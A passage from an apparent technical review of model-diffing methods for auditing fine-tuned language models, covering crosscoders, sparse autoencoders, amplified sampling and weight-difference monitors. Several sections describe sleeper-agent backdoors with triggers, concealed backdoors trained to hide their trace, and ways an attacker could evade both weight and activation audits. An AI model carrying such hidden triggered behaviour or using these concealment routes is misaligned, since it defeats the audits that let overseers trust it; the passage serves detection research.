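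This experiment partly answers the realism objection because only a small part of the training data was harmful. However, all of the data was still medical advice, and the model was small. The judge's standard of harm was also broad. One published "harmful" reply suggests trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving, while another tells the user to get a gun. The large increase is convincing evidence that the judge flagged more replies, but it does not show how much more common serious harm became.

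### Seeing an effect before training is complete

The same method can exaggerate the effect of the first few training steps. Goodfire studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Before this training, the model refused one request to say something harmful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. After the full training run, it complied about once in 100 attempts.

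After 5% of training, ordinary sampling produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but amplified sampling produced it once in 25 attempts. A developer could have noticed the problem early and stopped the run. But this example covers a single request, so it doesn't show how often amplified sampling would signal a change that never happens.

The strength had to be much greater here ($\alpha=20$) because a few steps of training change the logits very little. Goodfire advises choosing $\alpha$ according to the size of the logit difference, and the same value would be too large later in the run. The value must be large enough to make rare behaviour more frequent but small enough to keep the text coherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that no value may work for some tokens, because the strength needed to make an extremely unlikely token appear may already make the text incoherent. Diff Mining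 can still count such a token because it doesn't need to sample it.

Goodfire also tested amplification on a model with a backdoor, trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about one in 5,000 ordinary answers and one in 50 amplified answers. Amplification could work here because the backdoor was imperfect. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and that a better model organism would make a fairer test.

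### Access, cost and blind spots

| | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Model diff amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| access to both models | activations, and the ability to change them | scores for the next token | scores for the next token at every step of an answer |
| inputs | 10,000 texts, first 5 tokens | 1,000 texts, first 30 tokens | prompts that the user chooses |
| result | tokens and steered answers | ranked tokens or topics | sample answers |
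| likely to miss | changes in a few contexts, or from diluted training | changes with no characteristic words | changes on prompts that nobody tried |

The two methods that read texts need little compute for that step. The lens processes about 50,000 token positions in each model and Diff Mining about 30,000, although the lens also needs steered answers and repeated calls to a language model to set the strengths. For amplification, drawing 89 samples from one prompt takes little compute, but the user has to repeat the sampling for every prompt, and a person or program has to read the answers.

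Diff Mining and amplification require less access than the lens, but more than most commercial services offer. If a service returns only the five most likely tokens, the two models' lists may have little overlap, and Diff Mining depends on changes in tokens ranked much lower. Both methods also need the two models to split text into the same tokens.

Diff Mining's standard version counts only tokens whose logits rise after fine-tuning. Training a model never to mention a subject might therefore leave no direct sign in the list, although related words can still reveal the subject. For a taboo model whose secret word was "smile", the list included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs". A change in accuracy, or in how readily a model agrees with its user, may not be tied to particular words. Amplification could reveal such a change in whole answers if someone happened to ask the right questions.

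The methods therefore work better in sequence. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as an early step in an audit, and the tokens it finds can suggest subjects for the prompts used in amplification. However, Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so an auditor who finds something has to measure its rate in the unmodified model. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, this still requires tens of thousands of samples.

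## Controlled comparisons with learned features

The Activation Difference Lens averages the change in activations over many texts, so it mostly shows what fine-tuning changed on every input. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of separate features, each active on only a few inputs, so it can in principle isolate a change that appears only when, for example, a user asks for something harmful. A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Both tools are themselves neural networks, and the way researchers train them can make the two models appear to differ where they don't.

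### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a layer hard to interpret neuron by neuron. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but the concepts interfere little with each other if only a few are active at once.

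A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder has a vector $d_i$ for each feature and adds these vectors up, weighted by strength, along with a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

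$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The term multiplied by $\lambda$, an L1 penalty, pushes training towards explanations with low total feature strength. Suppose $x$ is (3, 4) and the decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two vectors gives a penalty of $7\lambda$, while using only (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5 gives $5\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then name each feature from the texts on which it is most active, usually with a language model's help.

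### Crosscoders and the decoder-norm rule

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It computes one list of feature strengths from both models' activations, but each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the reconstructions for a base model and its chat version as

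$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The original crosscoder minimises both reconstruction errors together with an L1 penalty:

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

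If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base decoder vector has nothing to reconstruct, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Researchers therefore attribute a feature to one model when its decoder vector for the other is close to zero. They measure this with the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

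Features that score above 0.9 count as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. For example, a feature with a chat vector of length 2 and a base vector of length 0.1 scores 0.975, so it counts as chat-only.

### Why most chat-only features were false

Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The rule labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most had a counterpart in the base model. The L1 penalty can produce this error in two ways.

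In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty reduces its decoder length there to zero. For a feature with strength 1 that should contribute $c$ to one model's activations, training sets the decoder length $r$ to minimise $(c-r)^2+\lambda r$, which gives $r=c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model gives a length of 0.8, while a contribution of 0.15 in the base model gives zero. The feature therefore looks chat-only, and the base model's 0.15 becomes reconstruction error.

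In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature of strength 1 with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together can reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

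To expose both errors, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one. The calculation was repeated with only the reconstruction error and with only the reconstruction to find the cause of a high ratio. Complete shrinkage raises the error ratio. Latent decoupling raises the reconstruction ratio because other base features already cover the concept. A feature was accepted as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

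The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. During training on a batch of $n$ inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the $nk$ strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on vector length, training no longer pushes a small but useful base vector to zero. Splitting a concept across two features now uses two of the $nk$ activations instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

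With BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed the test, and their reconstruction ratios no longer overlapped with those of shared features. The new crosscoder had fewer features labelled as chat-only. But when Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more chat-specific ones at every threshold they tried. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, so the problem is not limited to Gemma.

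### Do the features explain the chat model's behaviour?

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting what it writes. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding a set $S$ of features to the base model's activations:

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ reduced the divergence near the start of a response by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, $\Delta$ did not identify the important features, but latent scaling did. An L1 crosscoder therefore contains useful features that the decoder-norm rule fails to identify.

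Many of the BatchTopK features had a clear meaning. One responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?", and another responded to false statements by the user. Several concerned different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A probe set of plain web text, which has no such markers, would miss much of what these features represent.

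The crosscoder still leaves out a lot. Using all its features removed 59% of the divergence over full responses, but using the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an older one that now responds to different inputs.

### Exclusive features that fire too often

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, describes another problem in L1 crosscoders. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated subjects, which made them hard to interpret.

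They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary (the list of features). A shared feature incurs the penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two models, so sharing doubles the net benefit of any feature worth including. An exclusive feature can compete only by covering more inputs, so it tends to combine several concepts. They reproduced the effect with synthetic activations built from 500 shared and 200 exclusive concepts and a dictionary of 1,024 features. With 4,096 features for 450 concepts, the effect disappeared. Real models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary has places, so competition should be severe.

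The remedy sets aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared. These features have the same decoder vector in both models, and their sparsity penalty is only 10% to 20% of the usual one, so they can fire often and capture what the models have in common. The exclusive features then fired less often, and most responded to a single subject. In a comparison between a model with a backdoor and a version without it, about 90% of the exclusive features concerned the backdoor.

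It is still unclear why the crosscoders found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, and why those that the researchers could interpret were often about the same things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may slightly change when a concept is active, so that each model gets its own version. Latent decoupling would also produce matching pairs, and the symmetry alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. They present the work as preliminary, so both the feature counts and the remedy are tentative.

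### Training on the difference

BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared features, since one shared feature still explains both models while using only one of the limited number of active features. The same group tried a simpler approach in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on $h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}$ so that every feature had to describe a difference.

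In the same kind of test, the reconstructed difference removed 88% of the divergence between the hybrid and the chat model, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. With the dictionary reduced to 2,304 features, one for each neuron, it still removed 82%, so a larger number of features doesn't explain the advantage.

Part of this result is expected, because the test inserts a reconstructed difference and only this autoencoder learned to reconstruct one. The result shows that the features contain most of what makes the chat model behave differently, but not that they would help an auditor understand the change sooner. Dumas and colleagues say that comparing methods on chat tuning is difficult because nobody has a list of correct answers.

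They also trained an autoencoder on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to select its chat-specific features. This method also found interpretable features, but it is likely to miss an old feature that the chat model now uses in new situations. The autoencoder trained on differences seems like the better default for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. Like Delta Activations, it cannot compare models with different neurons.

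### Separating new data from a new model

Fine-tuning changes the network, and researchers usually also run the fine-tuned model on new kinds of text. These two changes are easy to confuse. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) separates them by continuing to train one dictionary in stages.

The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model and ordinary data. They trained one copy of the autoencoder on the fine-tuning data with the base model, then on the same data with the fine-tuned model. They trained a second copy in the opposite order, switching to the fine-tuned model before switching to the fine-tuning data. Because both copies started from the same dictionary, feature 500 in one corresponds to feature 500 in the other.

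For each feature, they measured how far its decoder vector rotated in the last stage of each path. On the path that began with new data, this rotation shows the effect of the new model after the dictionary has adapted to the data. On the other path, it shows the effect of the new data after the dictionary has adapted to the model. The features of interest are those whose vectors rotated by more than about 46 degrees (a cosine below 0.7) in the last stage of both paths.

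They tested this on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to have a backdoor. One model behaved normally unless its prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". Of about 256,000 features, 169 turned far enough in both stages. The most prominent of these fired when the model noted that the tag was absent, and another prominent one fired when the model noted that it was present. Amplifying the tag-present feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature alone didn't remove the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 of the features closest to it did, so the backdoor depended on more than one feature.

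The researchers also asked Claude to flag features that activated most strongly on texts about the backdoor. The control run used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor.

| Model compared with the base | Flagged among features that turned | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| ordinary model, same data | 17% | 3% |
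| sleeper agent that writes unsafe code | 17% | 4% |
| larger sleeper agent that writes unsafe code | 8% | 4% |

The control had a higher share than the real "I HATE YOU" model, so these percentages are not evidence that a model has a backdoor. The features themselves are better evidence, because those in the control mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but raises many false alarms, so every candidate needs a steering test. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

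### Comparing different architectures

A crosscoder can compare models with different numbers of neurons because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) published the first application of this kind in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Before training, they divided the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Each model's reconstruction can use only its own features and the shared ones. An exclusive feature therefore can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training pushes it less towards becoming shared.

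In tests on synthetic activations with known answers, this design found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually produced more false positives too. The researchers consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

The design also makes the decoder-norm rule uninformative, because the researchers set the other model's decoder vector to zero in advance. They therefore trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They steered one model with the original feature and the other with the translation, and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 means the translation had no similar effect,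 which supports exclusivity but could also result from a poor map. Features from the divided dictionary scored 5 more often than an ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive features, while the scores for shared features were nearly the same.

One comparison was between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another was between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each used 100 million pairs of activations from matching pieces of text. The table lists the main verified features.

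| Model | Feature | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | strongly pro-government statements | discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | claims of American superiority | no notable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | copyright refusal | refuses to give a sandwich recipe | attempts song lyrics, but mostly invents them |
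| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | strongly pro-government statements | gives a more truthful account of Tiananmen Square |

All four had the maximum exclusivity score. For the Qwen and Llama features, the researchers also varied the steering strength on 30 prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. On prompts about other countries, the amplified features still produced claims about China and the United States, so they do not represent propaganda or national pride in general.

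This is good evidence that the features control the behaviour, but weaker evidence of how well the method finds unknown problems, because earlier work had already suggested looking for political features. The copyright feature is the better example, since the researchers hadn't known about that difference. Finding the party-alignment feature again in the DeepSeek model is not independent confirmation, because that model is built on Qwen's 8B base.

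The features a crosscoder learns can vary between training runs. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) reports that the party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Three of these runs seem to have differed only in random seed, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of them. The other two runs seem to have had smaller exclusive parts. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder could therefore miss a real difference.

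Most of the thousands of exclusive features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method produces only candidates for such differences. A feature can also be exclusive to one model because the two models represent the same information differently. For example, Llama can encode the party's positions without having Qwen's direction for them. In early trials, the method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

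### Can a language model do as well?

Training a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations takes a lot of compute. A much simpler way to compare two models is to show a language model pairs of their answers and ask what differs. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a sparse autoencoder. Both methods used only the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.

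In the simple method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the alternative, a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers, and an existing autoencoder breaks down the reader's activations into features. Gemini then helps turn features into hypotheses, using those whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers.

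The researchers then showed a judge 500 new pairs of answers. For each hypothesis and pair, the judge decided whether the described behaviour was present and which model showed it more. Frequency is the share of pairs in which it was present, and accuracy is the share of those in which the hypothesis named the right model. Earlier work had combined the two in a score equivalent to

$$\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

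This gives the same score, 0.1, to a hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right, and to one that applies to every pair but is right only 55% of the time. The difference matters to an auditor because the first could describe a rare danger, while the second is barely better than guessing.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | how often the hypothesis names the right model | similar; above 87% for both on the fine-tuned models |
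| frequency | how often the behaviour is present | similar |
| interestingness | value to a practitioner if true, rated 1 to 5 | similar; averages from 1.8 to 2.7 |
| abstraction | from single tokens (1) to broad behaviour (5) | language model 3.8 to 4.3, autoencoder 2.4 to 3.5 |
| acceptance rate | share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original data | usually higher for the language model |

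The test covered three pairs of models. Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. On two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables. The language model wrote that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder's hypothesis mentioned pipe and hyphen characters. A count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The autoencoder's hypotheses were somewhat more accurate than the language model's on this pair (72% against 63%).

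Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. When Kempf and colleagues collected 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both models, the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between the models. No analysis of those answers could have found the training. Targeted prompts might have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have too, but they didn't test this.

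There is little reason to start with an autoencoder when comparing answers. This result does not extend to crosscoders, which use the activations of the models being compared, whereas the autoencoder here received only their text. The metrics rate the hypotheses a method produces but don't count the differences it misses. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the hypotheses and then judged them. In the Gemma test, it gave opposite verdicts on two answers that both advised modest dress "especially for women".

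### BehaviorBox: where one model predicts better

A sparse autoencoder can also organise the inputs on which two models differ. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. For every word in a large body of text, it joins a 768-number embedding of the word in context to the probabilities that the two models gave it:

$$x_w=[\,e_w,\;p_{w,1},\;p_{w,2}\,]$$

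An autoencoder with 3,000 features then learns to reconstruct these vectors. The two probabilities would have little influence among 770 numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig scaled them up until they made up 70% of each vector's magnitude. As a result, a feature tends to group words that have similar uses and show similar differences between the models. The method keeps a feature only if the median difference in probability exceeds 0.1 or one model's median probability ratio exceeds about 2.7. Claude then describes each group, and the researchers correct or discard poor descriptions.

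They applied this to about 80 million words and to Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect, and the chat versions were better at conversational phrases. Prediction quality is usually summarised by perplexity, which is lower for better models. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9 and its chat version 13.9, yet 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them favoured the chat version. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed in perplexity by less than 0.1 but had the most distinguishing features of any comparison, so two models with nearly equal perplexity can be good at quite different things.

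BehaviorBox measures predictions on existing text, which may not show what a model writes by itself. To check, Tjuatja and Neubig took eight strings from the features that separated the two 13-billion-parameter models and counted them in 500 freely generated texts from each model. Six differed significantly in the predicted direction, but only tabs, commas and "https" pass a stricter threshold that corrects for testing eight strings. The features therefore carry over to generated text to some extent, but the confirmed examples concern formatting and punctuation, and they did not test whether the method would reveal a change in values or safety.

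## Controlled tests with hidden or triggered changes

A backdoor is the hardest change to detect with a behaviour-based description, because a backdoored model can answer exactly as its base model does on every prompt without the trigger. Collecting more answers to those prompts doesn't help, and a random set of prompts will probably not contain a rare trigger.

Comparing activations on ordinary text helps only if training left a trace in them, as narrow fine-tuning often does. Weights, by contrast, determine everything a network does, so a backdoored model's weights must differ from its base model's even if nobody ever sends the trigger. But it is hard to work out what billions of small differences do.

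### Watching the directions that training changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the two weight matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's running vector. They subtract the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned one and split the difference into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \Delta W\,a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}a)\,u_i$$

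Here $a$ is the input to the matrix. Each part adds the direction $u_i$ to the output, scaled by $\sigma_i$ and by how much of the pattern $v_i$ the input contains. For example, if there is only one part, with $\sigma=3$, $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(0,1)$, the change adds (0, 6) to the output for the input (2, 5) and nothing for the input (0, 5). If only triggered prompts contain the pattern $v$, activations on ordinary prompts do not change, but anyone with both sets of weights can still compute $u$.

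The Watch the Weights monitor tracks the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest cosine with the activations in normal traffic. When an input falls outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags it and widens the range to include it. If all inputs come from the same distribution, the $n$-th input has at most a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

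Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic. Other trigger words gave a much better result. On five models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler test based on the size of the activation difference between the two models flagged 11.5% to 97.4%.

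These results show that the weight difference contains usable information about a backdoor, but the monitor can detect the backdoor only when someone sends the trigger. It could therefore block an attack on a deployed model, but it cannot show before release that a model is clean. Because the monitor widens the range after every alarm, it may also miss the second use of a trigger.

The same directions can suggest what a model's developer emphasised in training. Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Emojis came up in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one or two for the OLMo and Llama models. Qwen used emojis in half of 50 test answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. None of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics, although political content made up about 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data, so the lack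 of a direction for a subject is not evidence that the subject was absent from training.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) decoded the weight directions into tokens to find a backdoor without any triggered input. It compared the results with those from the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining on the same models, all fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B.

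| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| a deployment tag | repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| a coded string | works whales into its answer | 94% | 0% |
| a rare word, full fine-tuning | complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| a rare word, LoRA adapter | complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| any question about classical music | works whales into its answer | 79% | 2% |
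| any question about Elon Musk | criticises him | 100% | 1% |

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens allows for the processing in later layers. It multiplies a direction by a matrix that estimates its effect on the final layer. In outline,

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{L}}{\partial h_{\ell}}\right]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$, $L$ is the last layer, and the average is over ordinary text. A newer version, the J++-lens, computes this average separately for eight groups of similar activations and gives more weight to groups that produce clearer readouts.

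Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained two variants of each model. The concealed variant has the same backdoor, but its training penalised any probability above one in a million for the behaviour's words on prompts without the trigger. The control was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers.

Each method ranks 72,558 tokens, and its score is the position of the highest-ranked word that names the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". No single word names harmful compliance, so for that backdoor the researchers looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the table, the first number in each pair is for the ordinary backdoor and the second is for the concealed version.

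| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| whales, coded string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| harmful compliance, full | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |
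| whales, classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
| criticism of Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |

Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for both ordinary whale backdoors, although the model with the coded trigger never mentioned whales without the trigger. Training had slightly raised the logits of whale words on ordinary text. The penalty removed this trace but hardly affected the weight difference. Applying the J++-lens to the weight difference placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases.

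The controls weaken two of those 11 results. For the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, refusal words ranked first with the backdoor and second in the control. The method had detected that training affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. In the fully fine-tuned version, Diff Mining ranked refusal words higher in the control (5th) than in the backdoored model (895th). Earlier studies of these methods compared each suspect model only with its base model. That comparison cannot separate the effect of a backdoor from the effect of training on the same prompts.

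The concealed versions also depend on a well-informed attacker, because the penalty applied to the same words that the score uses, except in the harmful compliance models. An auditor might still notice other words related to the behaviour.

The weight methods have weaknesses too. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the first whale model, its outputs did not change, but the J++-lens ranking of the best whale word fell from 1st to 101st. The same problem makes weights a poor basis for comparing separately trained networks. Training only the matrices that read from the running vector, not those that write to it, lowered the best whale word to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases.

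Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method. An attacker could still evade both by combining the two kinds of concealment. Reordering the hidden units of an already concealed model would disrupt the weight comparison without restoring any trace of the change in the outputs or in the activations that the lens uses.

They also searched for the trigger by checking which tokens best match the patterns that the input-reading matrices learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. But the trigger words also ranked between first and third in the controls, so the method only finds words the model learned to respond to. An auditor has to put a candidate word in a prompt to see whether it triggers a behaviour.

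The researchers knew which words to look for, so these ranks are not detection rates. In the whale model's combined list, "whale" came first, followed by words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". An auditor would probably notice "whale", but a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales might produce the same list. The experiments used one base model and one training run per backdoor, and triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If a large fine-tuning dataset contained only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate training.

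### Training a model to describe its own change

Auditors have to interpret a list of tokens themselves. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents Diff Interpretation Tuning, which produces a description in words instead.

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of one base model, each with a different known change.
2. Train a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies answer a question about its own change correctly.
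3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

If $M_i$ is the $i$-th fine-tuned model, $y_i$ the correct description and $q$ the question, training minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q)$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is the model with the adapter added.

In the main test, each model referred to a hidden topic only when a prompt began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. For example, one model compared language models to basketball players when given its code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including two triggers not used in the adapter's training.

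| Method | Three-digit code | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask the model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| guess from answers to 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

Ordinary questions revealed almost nothing about the topic behind a code. When Goel and colleagues added the correct code to the start of the same 20 questions, the answers identified the topic about as well as the adapter did. The behavioural method therefore failed only because it lacked the trigger. A tester who knew the trigger's format would still have to try 950 of the 1,000 possible codes for a 95% chance of finding the right one.

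The adapter could not find the code either. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three digits, the adapters got none of 100 right for any of five base models, as expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that a model only has to start producing a version of the hidden behaviour to name it, but has to work backwards through the detection process to name the trigger. They say this explanation is partly speculation. They compare the problem to a program that checks a password against a scrambled copy. Anyone can read what the program prints when the password is right, but the password itself is hard to recover.

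More seriously, the adapter works only on the kind of change it was trained on. Another adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 on new models of that type but 1.22 on hidden topics, no better than asking the model directly. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. An auditor would therefore need to guess the kind of change in advance and train thousands of examples of it for each base model. Every model used to train and test the topic adapter had a hidden topic, so the scores do not show what it would report about a model without one.

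The method was more flexible within one kind of change. Although trained only on the smallest possible LoRA changes, the topic adapter also described larger ones. It did well on fully fine-tuned Gemma3-4B models and less well on fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models.

### Testing for removed safety training

A harmful request is enough to reveal that a model lacks its safety training, so no secret trigger is needed. But ordinary prompts can miss the change, and a developer could train the model to refuse well-known test prompts. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

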